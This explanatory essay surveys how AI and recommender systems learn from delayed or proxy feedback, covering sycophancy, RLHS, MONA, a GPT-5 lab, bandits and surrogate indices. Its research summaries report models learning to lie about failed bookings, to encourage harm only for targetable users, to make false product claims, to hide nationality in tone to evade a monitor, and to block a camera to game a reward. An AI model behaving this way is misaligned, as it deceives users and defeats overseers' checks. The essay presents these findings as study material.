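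OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to block releases over behavior problems even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction, which is harder because the company first needs a way to measure it. Statisticians can test whether an early measure is a good stand-in for a later outcome, but only if someone has recorded that outcome.

Waiting longer doesn't guarantee a better measure. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who consulted a sycophantic model about a conflict rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again than people who consulted a less agreeable one. They were also less willing to repair the conflict. The researchers measured intentions, so we don't know what participants did afterward. Still, a company that judged long-term satisfaction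 by how often people come back could reward flattery again.

### Learning to please simulated users

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined what behavior a model might learn when trained to get a thumbs-up. The researchers used language models to play the users and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on the simulated ratings. After each round of training, the new model held more conversations and received more ratings. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds.

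In one task, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. A real traveler might discover the lie at the airport, long after giving the rating.

In another task, users asked for advice as they would from a therapist, and some wanted encouragement for drug use or violence. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and behaved well with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's. Averages can easily hide a problem that affects 2% of users, which for ChatGPT at the time would have been 10 million people.

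Williams and colleagues tried several remedies, with mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the test scores. In the booking task, they had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The trained model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them. Cursor's Composer similarly learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits.

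Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behavior, so the experiments show what happens when a model is trained on flawed ratings but provide little evidence of how common such ratings are. They also tried training over conversations of up to ten turns to test whether planning ahead made the manipulation worse, but the training was too unstable for them to tell.

### Rating advice after the outcome

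Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation), trace the problem to the rater's forecast. A person who rates advice at the end of a conversation has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences the guess. The two kinds of rating correspond to two averages:

foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s)

hindsight value = Σ p(s) × U(s)

s is a possible state of the world, and U(s) is how well the user's decision would turn out in that state. b(s) is the probability the user assigns to s after the conversation, and p(s) is the probability assigned by a simulator that doesn't see the conversation. A chatbot can raise the foresight value by changing what the user believes, but it can't change p(s) by talking, so even an inaccurate simulator gives it no reason to mislead.

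Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. The cheapest one has no listed resolution, and there is a 30% chance that it is 8K. Buying a suitable television is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot is honest, the purchase has an expected value of 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4, so the shopper buys nothing and gets 0. If the chatbot claims that the television is 8K and the shopper is 90% convinced, the purchase seems to be worth 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. A rating at the end of the conversation is therefore 0.8 higher for the false claim, while a rating that reflects the outcome is on average 0.4 higher for honesty.

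Liang and colleagues trained chatbots in a simulated shop much like this one. Each customer chose among three products, whose features only the chatbot could see. A larger model played the customer, decided what to buy and picked which of two conversations it preferred. In the hindsight version, the larger model was shown whether the purchase had the feature the customer needed before it picked a conversation.

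They scored the results as in the example, except that a suitable purchase earned the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $1,860 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,438 would score 0.77. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1. DPO is a training method that learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while PPO keeps generating new answers and scoring them with a reward model.

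| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings, DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Immediate ratings, PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight ratings, DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight ratings, PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight ratings, PPO, with the chatbot's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something without the feature they needed. Anyone who compared these chatbots by satisfaction alone would have chosen the one with this score. The last row supports the claim that the simulator can be fairly crude. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), whose tests include a marketplace dataset, also reports that training on human feedback makes models significantly more indifferent to the truth.

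Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots based on Llama-3-8B with 200 people. Each person shopped for one product, rated the service, learned whether any purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
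| Regret rate (would return the item) | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots' first ratings were almost the same, so they didn't indicate which one had served people better. But the whole session took about five minutes, and nobody spent real money. The study shows that people change their rating when they learn that a factual claim was false, but not whether a simulator could predict how advice about a marriage or a career will turn out.

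The simulated customer also looked realistic in a separate check, where its preference matched that of most people in all ten scenarios. But ten is a small sample, and a simulator that agreed with most people only 75% of the time would still match them in all ten scenarios about 6% of the time.

Distant consequences also require a longer simulation. Suppose each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, with a discount factor of γ. Liang and colleagues show that if the simulation stops after N steps, the estimated difference between two policies can be wrong by up to

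γᴺ⁺¹ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and 50 steps, the error is at most 0.05 out of a possible total reward of 10. With γ = 0.99, it can be about 60 out of a possible 100. The bound also assumes that the simulation is accurate until it stops.

Work from 2026 is starting to address these longer periods. *E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) simulates people's work and home lives so that an action can affect what they do later. In one 60-day run, its evaluator found more meaningful chains of events and fewer repeated actions than in four simpler simulations. That makes the simulated lives more coherent, but doesn't establish that they predict what real people do. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for following real users, because a person learns some of what they need to judge an answer only after acting on it.

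### Rewarding one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a risk of training on distant outcomes. A system that learns from the final result can discover a series of steps that produces a high score in a way nobody intended. Each step may look harmless, so a person checking them one by one could miss the exploit.

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the current step to maximize

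r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for this step and the other terms are the discounted rewards for later ones. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) maximizes only

r₁ + approval₁

The approval is an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later. The overseer can be a person or a trained model and may take as long as necessary, but must not base the approval on what happened after the step. The system can still learn long plans if the overseer can see why each step makes sense. TAMER also ignores future rewards, but Farquhar and colleagues ignore them for safety.

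In the first test of MONA, a model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. It earns a reward for correct tests, whether or not they cover the whole problem. Suppose simple and thorough tests both earn 0.9, and the code then passes all the simple tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. Without discounting, ordinary training adds the rewards from both steps, for totals of 1.9 and 1.5, so it favors simple tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on that step's reward, which is 0.9 either way, so it favors neither.

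The results with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash matched what this arithmetic suggests. Ordinary training produced simple tests and high rewards, but the code did poorly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA model earned less reward but wrote better code. The setup was somewhat artificial, because the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve it.

In the second test, the model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

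With ordinary training, the model avoided the penalties but still scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. When only the applicant's nationality changed, from Welsh to English, the summary described the same finances more doubtfully. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

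The third test was a small grid world in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so an agent can cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in a second box to score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from data released with MONA, that the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of games and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9% of games.

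MONA's main drawback is that it rules out good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. During AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the program made a move that baffled expert players and later proved brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of the move, so a program trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it. One compromise is to train on outcomes a few steps ahead. In the grid world, a longer horizon helped when the overseer's judgments were unreliable, but it also made cheating more likely. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, for which they thought better monitoring was enough.

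The grid-world result also depended on an overseer with perfect foresight. Heath replaced it with two small trained models. One estimated how likely a move was to be part of the intended behavior, the other how likely it was to be part of the exploit, and approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, or about 30 full-length games, compared with about a million steps in the original experiment. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. This overseer also needs examples of the exploit, which makes MONA less appealing as a defense against exploits nobody has thought of.

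### Which feedback to trust

Farquhar and colleagues, responding to RLHS, accept that it addresses sycophancy but argue that for future systems with superhuman abilities, it would be safer to judge actions before their outcomes are known. They would leave sycophancy to other methods. Their method, MONA, can't prevent it, because a flattering answer earns approval in a single step. If the overseer is a user who enjoys flattery, MONA will reinforce it, so it wouldn't have solved OpenAI's problem in April 2025.

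One of their loan experiments shows the danger in simulated outcomes. They still trained the model one step at a time, but based its approval on the decision that a second, unchanging model made from the summary. The exploit came back because the first model learned to influence the second through its tone. RLHS also lets another model act on what the chatbot wrote and scores the result. This was fairly safe in the simulated shop, where the outcome depended on a fixed fact about the product, but the outcome in the loan task was flawed because it rewarded decisions based on nationality.

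Later feedback is therefore better when the outcome is what the designers care about and the system can't distort how they measure it. Go meets both conditions because the rules determine who won, so a system can safely learn moves that no expert would approve in advance. MONA makes more sense when the final score is flawed but a person can tell whether a step is reasonable. For example, a person can read a set of tests and judge whether they cover the problem.

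A chatbot can also learn to exploit missing outcomes. In the human study of RLHS, people who bought nothing received no further information, so they never learned whether they had missed a suitable product. A chatbot trained on such ratings could avoid low scores by discouraging purchases. The positive utility that Liang and colleagues reported suggests that their chatbots mostly avoided this, but something similar happened when Williams and colleagues filtered out lies about bookings.

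Personal advice is difficult for both methods. An overseer can't reliably foresee how a conversation will affect someone's life, and the eventual outcome has many other causes. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless proposes that developers offer an optional mode trained and tested for long-term benefit, using measures such as reduced regret and progress toward the user's goals. Users could choose whether the assistant should only help them or also challenge them.

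These measures reflect what users want better than a thumbs-up does, but they give a chatbot more time to influence users' answers. A chatbot that talks to someone every day for three months could improve their decisions or persuade them not to regret bad ones. Surveying users months later and keeping their answers out of the reward would reduce this risk, but repeatedly choosing the version with the best survey results would still slowly select for whatever improves those results, including persuasion.

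## Laboratory experiments as feedback: GPT-5 and protein production

Laboratory measurements are harder to distort than ratings, because a chatbot can influence the person who rates it but can't increase protein production by persuasion. However, the measurements use up chemicals and take days or weeks to arrive, so a system may get only a handful of chances to learn from them.

In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston biotechnology company, published a study in which GPT-5 designed experiments for a robotic laboratory. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the task as lowering the cost of cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes a protein by mixing the contents of broken-open bacteria, called lysate, with DNA, salts, sugars and other chemicals. The test protein glows green, so a mixture's brightness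 shows how much protein it has made.

Over six rounds and about six months, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. The best one made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, from Michael Jewett's laboratory.

After each round, software added the measurements to GPT-5's input, and the model used them to design the next mixtures. The study did not train GPT-5's weights, so without those results in its input, the model would have retained nothing from earlier rounds. Smith and colleagues write that the laboratory produced enough data to support reinforcement learning, but they don't report using the data that way.

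### What happens in one round

1. GPT-5 designs plates with 384 small wells. Each plate tests 78 mixtures four times, alongside controls.
2. A program rejects designs that the robots can't carry out. GPT-5 produces about twice as many designs as the round needs, to allow for rejections.
3. Software turns the designs into robot instructions, and people prepare and load the chemicals.
4. Robots fill the wells.
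5. The plates incubate, usually for 20 hours, but for up to 30 when the laboratory is busy.
6. An instrument measures the brightness of each well, and a program converts it into an amount of protein.
7. GPT-5 receives the results, analyzes them and writes notebook entries with new hypotheses.

Smith and colleagues don't say how long each step took, but incubation can't have been the main delay. The last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each, and a 20-hour incubation is only 4% of that. Many plates can also incubate at once. The laboratory ran 238 plates in those two months, about four a day. It ran 242 in the previous four months, about two a day, while staff were also fixing dispensing problems and buying new chemicals. Robot time and human preparation probably took up most of each round.

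### What changed between rounds

| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | No earlier results to learn from |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Some chemicals that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet access, analysis tools, Jewett's paper, more detailed data, new DNA and better lysate |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Little besides new results |
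| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | A rubric by human experts for choosing designs |

Performance jumped in round 4, but many things changed at once. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* points out that this makes the gains hard to attribute. Jewett's paper gave GPT-5 the recipe it was trying to beat, although the model had suggested several of that recipe's important ingredients, including ribose, before seeing it.

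Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty told R&D World that humans chose the scientific direction and the objective. Staff also loaded the robots and improved the measurements. In round 1, repeated tests of the same mixture could vary by more than 40%, and adjusting the chemical solutions brought the typical variation down to 17%. Getting the same precision just by repeating tests would have taken about 5.5 times as many wells.

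The study did not test another method of choosing the mixtures with the same robots. According to Zhang Yaqi's *AI杀入科学家“主场”！* (2026), a Chinese news report, Jewett objected that the robots had run about 30,000 experiments while his students had done 1,231 by hand. Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, partly agrees. In Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, he says the result came from the model's ability to run experiments, not from the model being especially smart. Ginkgo then planned a contest, to run from mid-October to the end of 2026, in which the robots would test recipes from both scientists and OpenAI's agents.

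### Results in plates and results in tubes

The $422 figure comes from small tubes, which staff filled by hand. Jewett's record also came from tubes, but most of GPT-5's feedback came from plates, where mixtures get less oxygen and make less protein. The plate results were therefore a stand-in outcome that wasn't very accurate. Of the six best mixtures that Smith and colleagues list, the cheapest in tubes made the least protein in plates, at 0.29 grams per liter. The one that made the most in plates, at 0.78 grams per liter, was fifth cheapest in tubes, at $466 per gram. Retesting several candidates in tubes avoided picking the wrong mixture from plate results alone.

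The saving came from both a cheaper mixture and a higher yield. A liter of the best mixture cost about $1,280, compared with $1,676 for Jewett's, and made 27% more protein. By a rough calculation from the published costs, more than four-fifths of the saving per liter came from using less lysate and DNA, the most expensive ingredients. The laboratory's standard procedure fixed the amounts of both, so GPT-5 probably wasn't responsible for that part of the saving. It contributed by finding mixtures that still made plenty of protein, with some help from the better lysate. Smith and colleagues compared their yield with the one Jewett's group had published, so differences between the two laboratories may explain part of the increase.

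OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that its results cover one protein and one production system. When the team tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins, six showed up on a standard gel and nine showed up in another test.

### Few large rounds or many small ones

If a laboratory can run four plates a day, 480 plates take 120 days however it divides them. But each round also adds a wait while the last plates incubate and the next designs are prepared:

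total days = plates / plates per day + rounds × wait

With a two-day wait in each round, six rounds take 132 days and sixty take 240. Running fewer rounds saves time, but each design then draws on less experience.

Statisticians study this trade-off with the multi-armed bandit, a problem named after slot machines. A learner repeatedly chooses among options whose average payoffs it doesn't know. In the batched version, it sees the payoffs only at the end of each batch. Its loss is the total shortfall compared with always choosing the best option. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, worked out the case of two options, and Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended it to any number. Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the smallest loss that a learner can guarantee is

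√K × T^(1 / (2 − 2^(1 − M)))

K is the number of options, T is the number of trials, and M is the number of batches. A payoff difference of 1 equals one standard deviation of the noise in a single measurement. The table gives the second factor for 36,000 trials.

| Batches | Loss, before multiplying by √K |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36,000 |
| 2 | 1,090 |
| 3 | 401 |
| 4 | 269 |
| 5 | 225 |
| 6 | 206 |
| 36,000 (full adaptation) | 190 |

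With six batches, a learner comes within 9% of the result it would get by adapting after every trial. It tries all the options equally, after each batch drops those that are clearly worse, and uses the last batch on the best one left.

The batches must grow at first. With three batches, the best sizes are about 400, 7,600 and 28,000. The first 400 trials are chosen before any results arrive and might lose 1 each, or 400 in total. Roughly n trials are enough to detect a difference of 1/√n, so the remaining options are within about 0.05 of the best, and the next 7,600 trials lose at most 380. By then the remaining difference is about 0.011, and the last 28,000 trials lose about 310. No batch dominates the total, and *Batched Nonparametric Bandits via k-Nearest Neighbor UCB* (2025) uses the same principle to set batch sizes. With three equal batches, the first alone could lose 12,000.

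In Perchet and colleagues' simulations with bell-shaped noise and 10,000 to 40,000 trials, a method using five batches did better than a standard one using about 50. The standard method usually did better in other settings, but it would be impractical when each batch takes months. Gao and colleagues found that choosing batch sizes during the experiment rather than in advance hardly improves the performance guarantee.

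These figures are for the worst case, when the differences between options make learning hardest. If one option is much better than the rest, a fully adaptive learner loses very little, and matching it takes more batches. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) gives a method whose guaranteed limit on losses in such cases is about T^(1/M) times that of a fully adaptive learner, where T is the number of trials and M is the number of batches. For 36,000 trials, that factor is 5.7 with six batches and 2.9 with ten.

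### Where a laboratory breaks the assumptions

The theory assumes a fixed list of options, each tried many times, but GPT-5 kept inventing new mixtures. If each of the 36,000 mixtures is a separate option, √K is 190, and the best loss the theory can guarantee is at least 36,000, no better than learning nothing. A small number of rounds can work only if the result for one mixture also helps predict the results for similar ones.

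*Optimal Batched Linear Bandits* (2024) shows that a handful of batches is still enough when each payoff is a weighted sum of an option's features. Protein yield doesn't follow such a simple rule. In round 6, mixtures without potassium phosphate made very little protein, those with 5 to 10 millimoles per liter made plenty, and those with more than 25 made almost none.

The theory also assumes that measurement errors are independent and that payoffs stay the same. Four copies of a mixture on one plate share the same lysate and incubation, so averaging them doesn't remove an error that affects the whole plate. When staff changed the DNA and lysate before round 4, they changed what every mixture could produce, which made the older results a less reliable guide.

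The goal also differs from that of Perchet and colleagues, who had in mind clinical trials, where every patient on the worse treatment counts as a loss. A laboratory that wants one good recipe loses only some chemicals when a mixture fails, so it can keep exploring until the last round.

Extra rounds give people a chance to find faults, a benefit that the formula leaves out. If Ginkgo had run all 480 plates at once, the dispensing problems in round 1 would have affected every one of them.

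In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, Zeng and Luo (2026) replayed 36 sets of existing protein measurements to test whether a language model makes good use of repeated feedback. They revealed 96 results at the start and 96 more in each of six rounds. The model, Claude Opus 5, read the results, adjusted a small prediction program and decided how to choose the next proteins to measure. In a second version, the model gave its advice only once, and the program retrained on the new data in later rounds.

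The two versions did about equally well at picking out the best unseen proteins, scoring 39.1% and 39.0%. The uncertainty was about 1.3 percentage points either way, so repeated advice may still have a small benefit. The GPT-5 study has no version with one-time advice, so we can't tell from it how much the repeated feedback helped.

### Training the weights on laboratory results

Other groups do use laboratory results to change a model's weights. They mostly work with protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences much as chatbots learn from text, and can generate new ones. In *Reinforcement Learning Guides Generative Protein Language Models* (2024, since revised), Stocco, Artigues-Lleixà and colleagues trained one to design proteins that bind to EGFR, a receptor involved in many cancers. Binding strength is measured by the concentration at which half the receptors are occupied,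 so a lower number means stronger binding. The natural protein's value was 47.4 nanomolar.

| Round | Laboratory data used in training | Designs that bound | Best binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 3 of 6 | 44.4 |
| 2 | Round 1 and a public contest | 9 of 21 | 12.3 |
| Final | Only the team's own measurements | 16 of 22 | 5.5 |

The team tested only 89 designs, and the best bound almost nine times as tightly as the natural protein. The 89 include designs from two unsuccessful attempts between round 2 and the final round. In one, the team weakened the penalty that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself, and far fewer designs bound. In the other, the penalty kept the model close to the original version, which had not yet learned about this family of proteins, and the designs probably drifted too far from the right shape.

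Stocco and colleagues also noticed that binding strengths in public databases often disagreed with their own measurements. A model trained on both gets conflicting rewards for similar proteins, so they dropped the public data for the final round. But they also changed the training algorithm and added filters based on their earlier results, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the new weights. Training only slightly improved how well the model's probabilities tracked binding strength, changing the rank correlation from −0.40 to −0.43.

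A team that can test only about 20 designs per round can't collect new data for every update. The final round of training therefore used off-policy data from the earlier rounds. Computer predictions provide much faster feedback, but models can exploit them. When Stocco and colleagues rewarded a model only for predicted similarity in shape, it generated longer and longer proteins, so they had to add a term for length.

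Some projects take more measurements instead of running more rounds. *Conditioning Protein Language Models Using High-Throughput Sequence-Fitness Data Collection* describes training on more than 100,000 measured enzyme variants. *Functional alignment of protein language models via reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that models trained on experimental results produced better proteins than the original models across five protein families.

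With only a few hundred measurements, it may be better not to update the large model's weights. *Steering Generative Models with Experimental Data for Protein Fitness Optimization* compared reinforcement learning on protein language models with methods that use the measurements to guide another kind of generative model as it designs each protein. The guidance methods performed better, and they can also help choose which proteins to test next.

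## Purchases and listening habits that appear weeks later

A customer who decides not to buy sends no signal, unlike a failed laboratory mixture, which still produces a reading. If someone clicked on an advertisement yesterday and hasn't bought anything, the advertiser can't tell whether that person has lost interest or will buy next week. Advertising systems still have to learn from such clicks, because the value of showing an advertisement depends on how likely a click is to lead to a purchase.

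### Clicks that may still lead to a purchase

Purchases can follow as much as a month after someone sees an advertisement, according to Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*. Chapelle's solution was to train two models together. One predicts p, the probability that a click will ever lead to a purchase. The other predicts the delay, which it assumes follows an exponential distribution. If the average delay is m days, a share e^(−t/m) of eventual buyers still haven't bought after t days. The probability that a click without a purchase so far will still lead to one is

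p e^(−t/m) / (1 − p + p e^(−t/m))

Suppose p is 0.1 and the average delay is five days. Of 1,000 clicks, 100 will eventually lead to a purchase, but only 18 will do so within a day. The other 82 are among the 982 clicks without a purchase after one day, so each of those 982 still has an 8.3% chance of leading to one. Naive training labels all 982 as failures and estimates the purchase rate at 1.8% instead of 10%.

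In Chapelle's model, a recent click without a purchase has little effect on training. In a standard logistic model, a confirmed failure lowers the prediction in proportion to the predicted purchase probability, here 0.1. A day-old click without a purchase lowers it in proportion to 0.1 minus the 0.083 probability that a purchase will still follow, or 0.017, which is about a sixth as much.

| Days since the click | Chance of a later purchase | Weight as a failure |
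|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 17% |
| 5 | 3.9% | 61% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 85% |
| 30 | 0.03% | 99.7% |

Real delays often don't follow an exponential curve. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) reports that in a dataset from the advertising company Criteo, over 58.7% of purchases came on the first day and the rest were spread evenly over a long period. A single exponential curve with that first-day share would put 99.8% of purchases in the first week. Predicting a different average delay for each kind of click helps, but *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) got better predictions on real data by dropping the exponential assumption. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (2021), from Google, reports that delays differ between advertisers and can change over time, and that one click can lead to several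 purchases.

### Training before the answer is known

*Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) points out that a separate delay model also makes a production system more expensive and complicated. Waiting 30 days for reliable labels would avoid this, but the predictions would be a month out of date.

*Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* describes a simpler method that continuously trained systems often use. The system records every click as a failure when it arrives, and adds a second copy marked as a success if a purchase follows. In the example, the training data eventually contains 1,000 failures and 100 successes, which gives a purchase rate of 9.1%. Weighting each failure by 1 − p, where p is the true probability of a purchase (here 0.1), brings the rate back to 10%. The true p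 is unknown, so the system has to use its current estimate.

*A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui and Fujita, 2020) also uses importance weights to correct for purchases that haven't happened yet. Its method beat an existing one on stored data and in live use. Another option is to wait briefly before labeling each click. With delays like those in the Criteo data, waiting one day would catch more than half of the purchases.

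The correction for duplicate records works best when traffic is steady. If clicks suddenly double, the recorded failures double at once, but most of the extra purchases arrive later, so the estimated purchase rate falls for a while even though customers are behaving as before.

### Predicting two months of listening from the first days

Unlike a purchase, a listening habit develops over many days, so the first few days provide some information about the rest. Spotify uses this to recommend new podcasts. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) measures a show's success by how many days a new listener returns to it in the 59 days after first hearing it. The median show in the paper's data averaged 3.4 such days. A new show has no complete results until it has been out for about two months.

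Their method starts with older shows whose results are complete. These show how listening usually develops, how much shows differ, and how closely early listening predicts later listening. When data on a new show arrive, the program updates its estimate for all 59 days:

μ′ = μ + C (S + V)⁻¹ (z − m)

μ is the expected listening on each of the 59 days, z is what a listener has done so far, and m is what the program expected for those days. S describes how shows differ on the observed days, C describes how those differences relate to differences on all 59 days, and V describes how listeners to the same show differ. The program repeats the update for each listener and adds up the days to get the expected total.

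A version with just one early measurement is easier to follow. If n listeners have tried the show,

new estimate = old estimate + c / (s + v/n) × (observed − expected)

Suppose older shows average 1 return day in the first week and 3.5 over the whole period. Across shows, the first-week averages have a variance of 0.1 (s), the totals have a variance of 1.2, and their covariance is 0.3 (c). The variance between listeners to the same show is 1 (v). Listeners to a new show average 1.4 return days in the first week.

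| Listeners so far | Estimated total, in days | Remaining standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 4.1 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.62 |
| Unlimited | 4.7 | 0.55 |

More listeners make the estimate more precise, but even an unlimited number leaves a standard deviation of 0.55 that only waiting can remove, because the first week doesn't fully determine what happens later.

The program chooses shows by Thompson sampling. It draws a random value for each show from the range its current estimate allows, then recommends the show with the highest draw. A show with few listeners has a wide range, so it sometimes gets the highest draw and the program keeps collecting data on it. As evidence builds up against a weak show, the program recommends it less often.

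McDonald and colleagues used recorded Spotify listening to learn the patterns from 200 older shows and test the method on 200 newer ones. With enough listeners, the first eight days accounted for half of the variation between shows, and the first month for 95%. A program that waited for complete results chose badly for the first 60 days. One that measured only whether people returned the next day did well for about a month, then stopped improving because it had settled on the wrong shows.

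The method needed the data from older shows. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025), a longer paper with the same main title, replaced the patterns learned from those shows with generic starting assumptions, and the method then did about as badly as waiting for complete results. The old records contained nothing about the new shows, but they helped because the method learned from them how to interpret early listening.

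### The live test at Spotify

Spotify then ran a two-month A/B test in a system serving hundreds of millions of users. Both versions ranked podcasts by

score = chance of a first listen × expected days of listening over 60 days

A show with a 10% chance of a first listen and 3 expected days of listening scores 0.3, while one with a 6% chance and 6 expected days scores 0.36. The control version estimated days of listening only from people who had discovered the show at least 60 days earlier, and gave newer shows a default value. The new version also used the incomplete records of people who had discovered the show more recently.

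| Change per recommendation seen | Recently released shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| First listens | Nearly +30% | Slightly lower |
| Days of listening over 60 days | Over +50% | +7% |
| Minutes of listening over 60 days | Over +50% | Over +10% |

Both versions showed almost the same number of recommendations, so the gains came from choosing better shows or matching them to the right people. The test supports the prediction method but provides little evidence about Thompson sampling, because the live system ranked shows by their average estimates and did not deliberately explore.

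The figures also count only listening that came directly from a recommendation. Total listening could have grown by less if people listened less to other things. Days of listening are also an imperfect measure of satisfaction, although they are better evidence of lasting interest than a click or the quick ratings that misled OpenAI in April 2025.

### How much waiting costs

When average payoffs stay the same, delay adds a fixed loss instead of multiplying the loss from learning, as Joulani and colleagues show with a method that stores results in a separate queue for each option. An ordinary learning algorithm takes results from the queues as if they had just arrived. When it needs a result for an option whose queue is empty, the system keeps choosing that option until one arrives. The loss compared with always choosing the best option is then limited by

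expected loss with delay ≤ expected loss without delay + Σ (gap × outstanding results)

The gap is how much worse an option is than the best one on average. The outstanding results are the largest number of that option's results missing at any one time, also on average. Suppose a show averages one fewer return day per listener than the best show, and at most 5,000 of its listeners have incomplete results at any one time. The delay then adds at most 5,000 return days to the loss from that show, however long the system runs.

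The queue works because a result from last month is as informative as one from today. This is no longer true if payoffs can change arbitrarily.

A fixed loss can still be serious if the options keep changing, since every new podcast brings a new wait. Zhang and colleagues simulated a catalog of 60 shows in which one show was replaced every day. Over 340 days, the method that used early listening lost less than half as much as the one that waited. Waiting had started to help after day 60 in the fixed catalog, but in the changing one many shows left before their results were complete.

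Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the loss, and this limit shrinks as early feedback becomes more informative. Before any complete results arrive, the limit is proportional to the uncertainty that could remain after early feedback if every listener so far had tried the show. In the example with 100 listeners, the standard deviation falls from 1.10 to 0.62, so the limit falls by about 44%. If early listening revealed nothing, the limit would be the same as when waiting for complete results.

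### When an early measure can replace the later outcome

Spotify's estimates improve as complete results arrive. A company that decides on an early measure and never checks the later outcome has no such correction, so it needs a good reason to trust the early measure. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for this. If A is the action or treatment, S the early measure and Y the later outcome, then

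P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S)

Once we know the measure S, knowing which treatment someone received must not help us predict the later outcome Y. A measure can correlate with Y and still fail this test, because the treatment may also affect Y other than through S.

One measure rarely captures everything a treatment does. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang therefore proposed combining many early measures into a surrogate index. Analysts use past records to find the average later outcome for each pattern of early measures:

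h(s) = average of Y among past people with S = s

They then compare the predictions for the two groups in a new experiment:

estimated effect = average h(S) with treatment − average h(S) without treatment

Suppose 60% of light viewers, 80% of moderate viewers and 95% of heavy viewers keep their subscription to a streaming service. In the control group, 30% are light viewers, 40% moderate and 30% heavy, so the index predicts that 78.5% will stay. A new design changes the shares to 20%, 45% and 35%, which raises the prediction to 81.25%, an estimated effect of 2.75 percentage points. This estimate is correct only if viewing captures the design's whole effect on retention and the old relationship between viewing and retention still holds.

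Randomizing the treatment doesn't guarantee either condition. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of free time, which makes people both watch more and keep their subscription. The index treats this association as an effect of viewing, so it overestimates the benefit of getting people to watch more.

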